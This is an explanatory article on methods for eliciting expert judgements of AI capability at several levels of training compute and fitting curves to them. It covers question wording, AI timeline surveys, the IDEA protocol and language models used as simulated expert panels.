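# Eliciting expert judgements to fit capability-versus-compute curves for AI forecasting

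## What a capability-versus-compute curve is and why experts are asked for one

A capability-versus-compute curve relates the computing power used to train an AI model to what the model can do. The horizontal axis shows training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). The vertical axis shows a measure of capability, such as the model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Because training compute grows by multiplication, forecasters plot it on a logarithmic scale and describe differences in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. For example, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP used a hundred times as much compute as one trained with 10^25, a difference of two orders of magnitude.

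Forecasters want a capability-versus-compute curve because they know far more about future compute than about future capabilities. Developers contract for chips, electricity and buildings years before a training run, so outsiders can project training compute some way ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, estimates that training compute for the leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace, compute increases tenfold every 15 to 20 months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, however, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) think it is unclear whether compute will keep growing at current rates through 2030. Even a perfect projection of compute would not show what models trained with it could do. No model has been trained with a hundred times the compute of today's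 largest, so nobody can test capabilities at that scale.

One remedy is to measure existing models and extend the line. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits S-shaped curves of benchmark score against the logarithm of training FLOP. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar curve along the upper edge of several thousand measured scores, to estimate what accuracy a developer can reach with a given compute budget. This works well enough within the range of the data, but beyond it the forecast depends mostly on the shape the forecaster has assumed. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows this with calendar time on the horizontal axis. It compares an exponential curve from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, with an S-shaped one. In the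 forecast to 2029, the exponential climbs ever faster while the S-curve flattens out. The S-curve fits the past more closely, but it also has more parameters, and the paper describes the comparison as not rigorous.

Past models are also flawed evidence because their methods improved while their compute grew. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, finds that models trained with ten times the compute have handled tasks roughly five times as long. But Qwen2 72B took about the same training compute as the older GPT-3.5 and can handle much longer tasks, so some unknown part of the fivefold gain comes from better methods.

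### Why scaling laws do not settle the matter

Scaling laws are the best reason to expect any regular curve. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text, and the training loss measures how far off its predictions are on average. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that this loss falls as a power law when compute and data increase, so that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. If the exponent were 0.05, ten times the compute would multiply the loss by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, and a hundred times the compute by about 0.79. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, scaling laws have held with surprising consistency over several orders of magnitude.

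But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a task calls on particular abilities. A slightly lower loss may come from better guesses at names and dates, or from better algebra. Many tasks also need a long run of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps and any error spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. To predict a score from a predicted loss, a forecaster would need to know how the loss translates into accuracy on that task's steps, which a scaling law doesn't show. Developers also keep training a model after it has learned to predict text. METR (2025) notes that measures based on text prediction miss the gains from this later training, including those of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

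Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has tried to bridge this gap with a model called the Direct Approach. It uses the scaling of text prediction to derive an upper bound on the compute needed to automate high-quality reasoning. Because this is an upper bound rather than a best guess, Epoch then shifts the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, multiplying each value's distance from that point by 5/7 on a logarithmic scale. The 5/7 factor is a judgement, and it lowers a requirement of 10^32 FLOP to 10^30.

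If judgement enters anyway, there is a case for collecting it openly and from several people. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. Elicitation has two advantages for compute curves. First, an expert may know which failures of current models went away at the last increase in scale and which did not, which a table of scores does not show. Second, experts can be asked what more compute would achieve with the methods of a stated year, whereas the historical data come from a period when methods kept changing.

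Experts have seen no model at these scales either. An expert's answer about 10^29 FLOP may just be a mental extrapolation of past trends, in which case the forecaster would be mistaking an extrapolation for evidence. This is why the method includes tests, and why it matters what kind of curve the experts think they are describing.

### Levels and milestones

Two curves go by similar names. A level curve gives the capability a model would have at each amount of training compute, such as the share of a set of tasks it would solve. A milestone-probability curve gives the probability that a given amount of training compute, C, is enough to reach a named milestone. It can be written as P(C) = Pr(T ≤ C), where T is the smallest amount of training compute that suffices. Both curves rise with compute and can run from 0% to 100%. At 10^27 FLOP, a value of 50% on the level curve means that a model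 would solve half the tasks, while on the milestone curve it means there is an even chance that the milestone is reachable with that much compute.

A curve showing the probability that models have reached a capability can look very different from a curve showing their level of capability. For example, an expert might be certain that models will go from solving none of a set of tasks to solving all of them at one sharp threshold of compute, but not know where the threshold lies. If she gives it a 20% chance of falling in each of the five orders of magnitude between 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP, her probability that it has been passed is 20% at 10^26, 40% at 10^27, 60% at 10^28, 80% at 10^29 and 100% at 10^30. This probability rises gradually only because she is unsure where the threshold is. Someone who mistook the probability curve for a level curve would expect models to solve 40% of the tasks at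 10^27 FLOP, which she regards as impossible.

Asking an expert who expects a sudden jump for her "expected score" does not help. At 10^27, she sees a 40% chance of a score of 100% and a 60% chance of 0%, which again averages to 40% and produces the same gradual curve. Her median would be 0% at 10^27 and 100% at 10^28, which is closer to what she believes but makes her sound sure of where the jump comes. Only the spread of her answer shows that she expects a jump. She would have to say "either 0 or 100", while a colleague who expects steady improvement might say "40%, give or take ten points". A forecaster who records only one number per person cannot distinguish these beliefs.

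An expert's forecasts of levels can be converted into milestone probabilities. If the milestone is "solves at least 80% of the tasks", its probability at a given amount of compute is the probability the expert assigns to a level of 80% or more at that compute. A milestone curve can't be converted back into levels, because it doesn't show how models perform before they reach the milestone.

The best-known discussion of this kind concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) asked how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP would be enough to train such an AI with 2020 methods. His answer was 90%. He read the corresponding figure in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the compute required from comparisons with brains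 and evolution, as about 50%. These are two people's values for one point on a milestone curve. In a footnote, he suggests asking about 10^29 or 10^41 FLOP instead when everyone present agrees about 10^35. Answers for all three amounts would give three points on the curve.

Milestone curves of this sort are hard to check. Cotra's distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI objects that models of this type tend to forecast only human-level AI. Little can count against these forecasts until human-level AI arrives or clearly fails to arrive. A level curve can be tested sooner, because each new large model's score can be compared with the curve's prediction.

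### A worked case and the steps of the method

Suppose a forecaster chooses a fixed set of tasks and asks an expert what share of them the best model would solve if its developer trained it with a given amount of compute and the methods available at the end of 2026. The expert answers for five levels of compute. The answers below are invented.

| Training compute | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
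| 10^25 FLOP | 10% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 25% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 50% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 60% |
| 10^29 FLOP | 90% |

Each row is an elicited point, one expert's judgement of capability at one stated level of compute. The points belong to a level curve and rise unevenly, by 25 percentage points between 10^26 and 10^27, by 10 over the next order of magnitude and by 30 over the last. The expert may have a reason for the slower rise to 10^28, such as a shortage of training data at about that scale, or may have been inconsistent. We can't tell which from the five numbers alone.

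The full method runs as follows.

1. The forecaster chooses the capability measure and the levels of compute, and words the question so that every expert imagines the same training methods.
2. Several experts answer, each with a range as well as a best guess, and the forecaster combines their answers.
3. The forecaster fits a capability curve, a function that gives the capability measure for any level of compute, to some of the elicited points.
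4. The remaining elicited points, called held-out points because the fit did not use them, serve as a test. The forecaster compares each with the value that the curve gives at the same compute.
5. A projection of training compute turns the curve into dates.
6. A correction allows for better algorithms, usually by replacing training compute with effective compute, which multiplies it by the efficiency gained since a base year.
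7. As developers release larger models, the forecaster compares their measured results with the curve.

Agreement with held-out points in the fourth step shows that the experts' answers are consistent with each other and follow the assumed curve. The experts could still all be wrong about AI, and we can find that out only by comparing the curve with real models, as in the seventh step.

### How much of this exists in print

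Existing studies have carried out most of the steps, but usually without compute on the horizontal axis or without elicited judgements as the points. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* and the work of Zhang and colleagues put compute on the horizontal axis and fit a level curve, but they fit it to measured scores. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model, contains a level curve from effective compute to the share of work tasks that AI can automate, and users set its parameters.

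In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, one analyst guesses the slope, with tenfold effective compute adding a little over one standard deviation of ability within a human profession. One standard deviation is about the distance from the median professional to the 84th percentile. The guess has "huge error bars" and rests partly on exam results, where GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The slope is one person's judgement and has no set of data points behind it, so none can be held out to test it.

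Expert surveys are closer to the elicitation half of the method, but they mostly ask about time. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asked respondents how many years it would take AI to be able to complete given portions of human tasks, at probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, so that a distribution could be fitted to each person's answers. This also fits a curve to elicited points, but the curve tracks milestones over years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports predicted performance levels. Its median expert predicted that the best accuracy on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at a later date. Neither format separates an expert's beliefs about compute from their beliefs about budgets, chip supply and new ideas. The Institute also found that models had outpaced most of its forecasters'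 near-term expectations on benchmarks. This is a reason to separate those beliefs, because a single missed date does not show which one was wrong.

A few exercises have asked for forecasts that assume a given level of AI capability. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting) estimated what would follow from several hypothetical evaluation results. The published work closest to the full method is the pilot by Murray and colleagues, who asked for a probability of harm at five levels of benchmark difficulty and interpolated a curve between the answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) generalises that design, again with about five capability levels. Both estimate risk from capability, whereas a capability-versus-compute curve must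 estimate capability from compute.

Searches of arXiv and the wider web up to October 2026 found no published exercise that elicits expert judgements of AI capability at several levels of training compute, fits a curve to them and tests it on held-out elicited points. Such work may still exist, because the searches were not exhaustive and could have missed a study that described the same procedure in other words. AI developers or forecasting firms may also have done it without publishing.

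## Choosing the capability measure, the compute levels and the question wording

Before asking experts for estimates, the forecaster has to decide what they should estimate, at which compute levels, and what they should assume about everything else. Seemingly trivial differences in wording have moved survey answers by decades.

### The capability measure

The vertical axis could show a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves, the length of task it can handle, or the probability that it has reached a milestone. Experts need to be able to judge the measure, and it should still have room to rise at the largest amount of compute in the question. Somebody also has to be able to score real models on it once they exist.

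| Measure | Can experts judge it? | When does it saturate? | Can anyone score it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Yes, if they follow the benchmark | Often early | Yes, cheaply |
| Share of a fixed set of tasks | Yes, if they can read the tasks | Later, if the set includes very hard tasks | Yes, if the tasks and the marking stay the same |
| Length of task | Yes, up to lengths they have experience of | No ceiling, but timed tasks run out | Yes, at growing cost |
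| Milestone probability | Only as well as the definition allows | Once models pass the milestone | One yes or no, often open to dispute |

Benchmark scores have a published record that experts can reason from, but errors in the answer key distort the top of the scale. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a flawless model scores about 95%, so a curve that approaches 100% will eventually predict scores that are too high, even if the experts are right about AI progress.

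Measuring capability by task length avoids a ceiling on scores. But if tenfold compute lets models complete tasks five times as long, a model that manages eight-hour tasks at 10^26 FLOP would manage 200-hour tasks at 10^28. To check that, someone would have to write tasks that take a skilled person five working weeks and pay people to do them. The forecaster must also state a success rate, because a model can complete longer tasks half the time than it can 80% of the time.

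The choice of measure can also change how far apart two groups seem to be. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, an AI developer. On a milestone question, 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On a share-of-work question, 5% of US workers and over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The staff were a little over twice as likely to give the optimistic answer to the first question and more than ten times as likely for the second. Part of the second gap may come from differences between the groups' jobs, since each person answered about their own. To get comparable answers, a forecaster has to show every expert the same tasks, which is why the running example uses a fixed set.

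### The compute levels

A logistic curve that runs from 0% to 100% has two adjustable numbers, its midpoint and its slope. Two answers determine both, so a third is needed to check whether the expert's beliefs follow such a curve at all. If the forecaster also estimates a ceiling below 100%, the check takes a fourth. The pilot by Murray and colleagues used five levels, which leaves one or two answers to hold out of the fit. Using many more levels would ask a lot of each expert, because a low, middle and high estimate at each of five levels already comes to 15 numbers.

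An order of magnitude is a sensible distance between compute levels. In the running example, the share of tasks rises by an average of 20 percentage points per order of magnitude. If the levels were half an order apart, the average rise would be about 10 points, which is no more than the uncertainty many experts would put on each answer. Wider spacing can hide changes in the rate of progress. A forecaster who asked only about 10^25, 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP would have received answers of 10%, 50% and 90%, which rise evenly, and would not have learned that this expert expects slow progress between 10^27 and 10^28.

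The range should cover the compute levels that matter for the forecast, and experts should disagree about at least some of them. A level at which everyone answers 0% or 100% gives little information about the slope. For this reason, Kokotajlo advises asking about a different level when a group agrees about 10^35 FLOP. He chose 10^29 as the lower alternative because he expected a language model of that size to surpass humans at predicting text, and 10^41 as the higher one because it would be enough to re-run evolution without shortcuts.

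At least one compute level should be one that existing models have reached. Developers have trained models with 10^25 FLOP, so the forecaster can test a recent one on the tasks and compare its result with the expert's estimate of 10%. The model has to be recent because the question assumes end-2026 methods. A large mismatch would mean that the expert misjudges present systems or has misread the question, and either mistake would probably also affect the expert's estimates for 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP.

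Experts disagree about what AI can already do. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, considered even the slow scenario close to artificial general intelligence. Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Two respondents who differ that much about today could give the same forecast and mean different things by it. Murphy's team had tested versions of the question with a section on current capabilities, but he pointed out that longer surveys add their own noise and bias. Including a single compute level within the range of existing models gives similar information and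 adds less to the survey.

### Which way round to ask

The forecaster can name an amount of compute and ask what a model trained with it could do, or name a capability and ask how much compute it would take. An expert with one definite curve in mind would describe the same curve either way. Nobody seems to have tested whether experts' answers to the two compute questions agree, but surveys about dates are a close parallel.

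AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses two forms of question. In the fixed-years form, respondents give the probability that AI will reach a milestone by a stated year. In the fixed-probabilities form, they give the year by which the probability reaches a stated value. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers from the 2023 round, in which half the respondents got each form, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents asked when this would become 50% likely gave a median answer of 20 years. Among those asked for the probability at fixed times, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

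The same thing happened with a narrower milestone, the automation of retail sales work. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave it a 50% chance by 2043. In the other group, about 85% of respondents expected the chance to reach 50% in 2043 or earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the main paper on that round, also reports that the fixed-years form produced later predicted dates. If compute questions behave like this, experts asked to name a capability at 10^27 FLOP will sound more cautious than experts asked to name the compute for a given capability. It isn't known which form gives more accurate forecasts.

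Fixing the compute levels means that every expert answers about the same levels, so the forecaster can combine the answers directly. It also keeps the answers within limits, because a share of tasks must lie between 0% and 100%. If the question asked for the compute instead, the answers would have no upper limit, and some experts would say that no amount is enough. Answers about time also have no upper limit, and a few enormous ones can dominate the mean. For the automation of all occupations, Adamczewski's table gives a median of 70 years until a 50% chance and a mean of about 784,000 years.

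The compute levels should also stay the same between groups and between rounds. AI Impacts asked about 10, 20 and 40 years for tasks but 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations, so Adamczewski had to fit a curve to each person's answers before combining them. In the 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the longest period was 50 years for the main sample of 289 researchers but 40 years for a smaller group from an earlier survey. "In 20 years" also means a different date in each round. "A hundred times today's largest model" would shift in the same way, but an absolute amount such as 10^28 FLOP would not.

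### Tasks and occupations

The definition of the milestone has a larger effect in the AI Impacts surveys. Besides high-level machine intelligence, the surveys ask about "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents put the two events generations apart, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. The figures below for the first three rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Those for the fourth, which researchers answered in December 2024, come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

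| Survey round | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap was more than sixty years in each of the first three rounds and is now just under sixty. The cause is unknown, according to the survey paper, but Bouchard quotes several possible explanations from it. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations followed a series about particular jobs, which may have changed how people thought about it. Some respondents may also have estimated when society would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

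The same expert's answers may produce very different curves depending on whether the question is "What share of these tasks could the model solve?" or "What share of this job could the model do?" A forecaster who uses only one wording can't detect this, however sensible the answers look. Giving a random part of the panel a second version would show how much the wording changes the answers.

### What the expert should assume

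What a model can do depends on other factors besides compute. If the question doesn't specify them, each expert will make their own assumptions, and their answers will be points on different curves.

The training methods matter most. In a reply to *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Kokotajlo explains that more compute moves us to the right along a distribution of compute requirements, while better knowledge moves the whole distribution to the left. Suppose one expert imagines training a 10^29 model with the methods of 2026, and another imagines using the methods of the year when it is actually trained. At the recent growth rate, compute takes 30 to 40 months to grow by two orders of magnitude, so the second expert may be allowing for several more years of research than the first.

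AI may also progress more in those years than it would have in the past. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is a good reason for the question to specify which year's training methods to assume. The resulting curve is hypothetical, because nobody will train a 10^29 FLOP model with 2026 methods. The forecaster has to correct for better algorithms afterwards, but that correction is explicit and the same for every expert's answers.

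"End-2026 methods" still needs some interpretation. Engineers have to adjust a method when they scale it up, and an expert who assumes they won't will predict failures that a competent developer would prevent. The question can allow adjustments to known methods but exclude new inventions.

The question wording should also specify what training data to assume. Suppose a shortage of training text explains the slow rise to 10^28 FLOP in the running example. If experts must "assume enough data of the usual quality", the shortage no longer applies and the 60% should be higher. If they must assume the developer has only the data available at the end of 2026, the shortage is a valid reason for the slow rise. Either rule works, but the second makes the curve a better guide to what a developer could actually do.

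Many models do better when they use more inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses while answering, or when they can try again. LEAP therefore counts a capability only if the computation costs no more than a human professional would earn for the same time, and if the system is about as reliable as the professionals. A compute question can use the same cost limit and also specify the number of attempts. It should also list the available tools, since a model that can run code and search the web may solve tasks that it could not solve without them. The LEAP question covers what AI can do and excludes adoption, so that regulation or slow-moving companies do not affect the answer.

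### Twelve more orders of magnitude

It takes a lot of work to get people to imagine a distant level of compute, as Kokotajlo's question about 2020 methods shows. He asked readers to imagine that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes all computers 12 orders of magnitude faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Projects that actually used 10^23 FLOP, such as the language model GPT-3, would then use 10^35. He asked readers to set a timer for five minutes and list what people could build. He then asked how likely transformative AI would be to appear by the end of 2020, and told readers to ignore side effects, such as the fairy's visit making people more worried about AI safety.

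He offered five answers to the first question: a game-playing system the size of a human brain, a very large language model whose copies work together like a bureaucracy, a simulation of evolution, automated engineering by trial and error in simulators, and a rough simulation of a brain with a search over the missing details. He thought all five were likely to be transformative. His own estimate was 99%, which he lowered to 90% to allow for other people's judgement and for things he had not thought of.

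The story is meant to stand for the technical question of whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods, but the match isn't exact. Researchers with a trillion times more compute would run experiments that are impossible in reality, and by 2020 they might have found better methods. Someone could therefore give a higher answer to the story than to the technical question. A critic of the post also objected that the five sketches describe how people would spend the compute but leave readers to conclude for themselves that something powerful would come out.

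Kokotajlo later reduced his answer to 80% and broke down the remaining 20%. Scaling laws might stop holding, so that larger language models and game-playing systems no longer improve as expected. He gave this sort of failure about a 15% chance, and a 30% chance that the other three approaches would then fail too, which together account for about five percentage points. Another ten points were for the possibility that important abilities require training on very long tasks. The model would then have to work for a long time before getting feedback on whether it had succeeded, so each piece of feedback would take far more compute. The last five were for unknown problems, such as a missing ingredient that even a huge search would not find. He preferred to treat a shortage of data as something that would delay the date, and left it out of the compute question. Another expert might reasonably have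 subtracted it here, which is one more reason for a rule about data.

The post also included a poll, and nearly everyone who took part agreed with him. He had expected many answers of 10%, 20% or 50%, and when he talked to people afterwards, he found some who were below 80%. The poll came after his own answer of 90% and his argument for it, so readers may have anchored on his figure, or most of those who took part may have already agreed with him. A forecaster can avoid anchoring by collecting each person's answer before showing them anyone else's.

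Forecasts are very sensitive to such probabilities. On Kokotajlo's rough calculation, raising Cotra's probability for 10^35 FLOP from 50% to 80% would move her median date for transformative AI from around 2050 to around 2040.

### Reporting answers in the terms of the question

LEAP gave respondents three scenarios and asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as "best matching" the general level of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the results as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

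Bouchard made three objections. First, nobody could choose anything slower than the slow scenario, which included household robots that could load a dishwasher. Forecasters on the site Metaculus, whom she considers optimistic about AI, did not expect such robots until 2032. Second, the summary left out the words "best matching", so it seemed to give the probability of the scenario itself. Third, a share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not give that candidate a 55% chance of winning.

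Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her mean forecast of the vote share, weighted by these chances, is 26%, but her median is 10% because she gives the low vote an 80% chance. Which figure she should report depends on how the organisers score her, and neither matches the 20% chance she gives to rapid progress.

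The Institute chose this design because whether progress was "rapid" is a matter of opinion, and a later vote gives the organisers something to score forecasts against. Murphy defended that choice and argued that "best matching" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario, but he agreed that the summary should have kept the phrase. By early December 2025 the Institute had changed the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The first objection remains unresolved, because only a second version with a lower bottom scenario could show whether the choice of scenarios influenced people.

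The same mistake is easy to make with capability curves. In a summary of the running example, "a 60% chance that a 10^28 model can do the work" would misreport a capability level as a probability, and "a 10^28 model will solve 60% of the tasks" would leave out the assumption about methods.

### A question for the running example

The wording below combines these choices. The expert in the running example would give the same five shares as before, as middle estimates. An answer to the second part that is consistent with those shares would lie between 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP. Half the panel, chosen at random, would answer the second part first.

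> **Part 1.** Consider the best model that any developer could train with 10^25, 10^26, 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP. Count all compute in the final training run, including any training after the model has learned to predict text, but not experiments or failed runs. The developer uses methods and data available on 31 December 2026, plus any data it can generate with those methods. Its engineers may adapt known methods to a larger scale but may not invent new ones. The model attempts each attached task once and can search the web and run code. On each task it may use computing power costing up to what a skilled person would earn for doing that task, at end-2026 prices and wages. It solves a task if its answer meets the attached marking scheme. Ignore regulation and whether anyone would choose to use the model. What share of the tasks would it solve at each level of compute? Please give a middle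 estimate that the true share is equally likely to be above or below, a low estimate with a 10% chance that the true share is lower, and a high estimate with a 10% chance that it is higher. **Part 2.** Under the same assumptions, how much training compute would the best model need to solve 75% of the tasks? Please give low, middle and high estimates in the same way, or write "no amount" if you think more compute would never be enough.

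## Collecting and combining the experts' answers

One expert's five answers are enough to draw a curve, but forecasters can rarely tell in advance which expert to trust, so they usually ask several and combine their answers. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) describes two ways of doing this. In behavioural aggregation, the experts talk until they agree on a common judgement. In mathematical aggregation, they answer separately and a formula combines the answers. The IDEA protocol, which researchers have used in the most closely related AI work, includes a discussion but still combines the answers with a formula.

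### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) began with requests from the Australian government for better judgements about biosecurity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set out the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts first study the questions and answer them alone. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers under codenames, and the experts discuss why the answers differ. Each expert answers again in private, and an analyst combines these second answers. The discussion lets experts share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently, and they don't have to agree.

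In one example from the guide, experts estimated the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one answered 0.5 or lower, but the other answer was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, only three people changed their estimates, including the outlier, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. One extreme answer could distort the mean in the same way in the second part of the proposed compute question, where answers have no upper limit.

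For each quantity, IDEA asks four things in a fixed order. For the share of tasks that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would solve, they would be:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible share?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible share?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true share lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give their bounds first because people who have already named a best guess tend to stay close to it. The words "realistically" and "plausible" in the questions discourage bounds of 0% and 100%, which would always contain the true value but would be uninformative. Confidence starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is more likely to fall outside their range than inside it.

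The wording proposed for the running example instead set a 10% chance that the low estimate is too high and a 10% chance that the high estimate is too low, which makes an 80% interval. Hemming and colleagues warn that many experts find fixed levels like these difficult, especially without an interviewer to help. They cite an experiment in which experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level, even though the analyst later rescaled every interval to a common level.

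The rescaling assumes that an interval widens in proportion to the confidence attached to it. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lowest and highest values, C is the expert's confidence and S is the level the analyst wants, then

lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose the expert in the running example gives a best guess of 50% at 10^27 FLOP and is 60% confident that the true value lies between 35% and 70%. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60. The lower bound moves from 35% to 30% and the upper from 70% to about 77%.

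Near the ends of the scale, the formula can give impossible values. If the same expert's range at 10^29 FLOP is 75% to 98% around a best guess of 90%, again with 60% confidence, the new upper bound is 100.7%. The guide's remedy is to cut the bound off at 100%. An analyst could also stretch the interval on the logit scale, where the logit of a share p is ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. This gives an interval of about 68% to 99%, which allows for the possibility that a few tasks stay unsolved. Either way, the analyst constructed the rescaled interval, so experts should see it before the second round and correct it if it misstates their view.

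IDEA also doesn't define "best guess". Some people will give the value they think most likely and others the middle of their range, and near 100% these can differ by several percentage points. The earlier wording is better for a compute question because it defines the middle estimate. Questions for a milestone-probability curve omit the fourth part, because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

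### Risk estimates at five levels of capability

The pilot by Murray and colleagues came from SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk. SaferAI's fuller method covers every parameter of a risk model, such as the number of attackers or their chance of getting through each stage of a cyberattack. Murray and colleagues ask experts, for example, how likely a criminal group is to develop a type of malware if a given coding task is the hardest that its AI model can solve more than nine times in ten. About five such tasks, from easy to hard, set the capability levels to interpolate between.

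Much of this also works with compute on the horizontal axis. Experts can answer questions about five hypothetical models, give a range for each, and revise after a discussion. But SaferAI's question is easier in one respect, because its horizontal axis is capability. An expert can read the benchmark task and work out what else a model that solved it could do. "10^28 FLOP" describes only the size of a training run, so the expert first has to judge what such a model could do.

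Compute has an advantage over benchmark tasks because its levels can be evenly spaced. On a log scale, the step from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP is as long as the step from 10^27 to 10^28, whereas benchmark tasks are only ranked by difficulty. In SaferAI's application of the method, estimates of risk rose more steeply across five tasks from BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities, than across five from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, could not explain the difference. BountyBench may be more relevant to the attacks, or its five tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty. If the curve is plotted against compute instead, uneven spacing between levels can't be the cause of a steep stretch.

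The human part of the study took a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The risk model had ten parameters, each with five capability levels, so a full set required 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a written reason. To reduce the work, the team did not ask about steps in the attack that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Murray and colleagues estimate that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work per expert. A single capability curve needs only five estimates, or 20 numbers with the four-part question. Five questions is well within the IDEA guide's recommended maximum of 15 to 20 a day, although the experts would also need time to read the tasks.

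### Language models as simulated experts

Because of this cost, people made estimates for only one of SaferAI's nine risk models. For the rest, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the risk model that both groups worked on, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human figures and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound through the risk model, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

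The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the humans did, and they sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable model, which contradicts the question's assumptions. The humans' answers rose more steadily. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the humans saw all five tasks together and felt their numbers should rise. A panel that sees all five compute levels at once may give rising estimates for the same reason.

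Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated both SaferAI studies with other language models. Fritz also co-wrote the cybersecurity study, so the check is not fully independent. In the pilot, two panels of human experts had answered the same questions, and their averages were 16.6 percentage points apart. GPT-5.1's simulated panel came within 5 points of one of them, closer than the human panels were to each other. The comparison mostly shows how far apart two groups of experts can be, which a forecaster with a single panel would not see.

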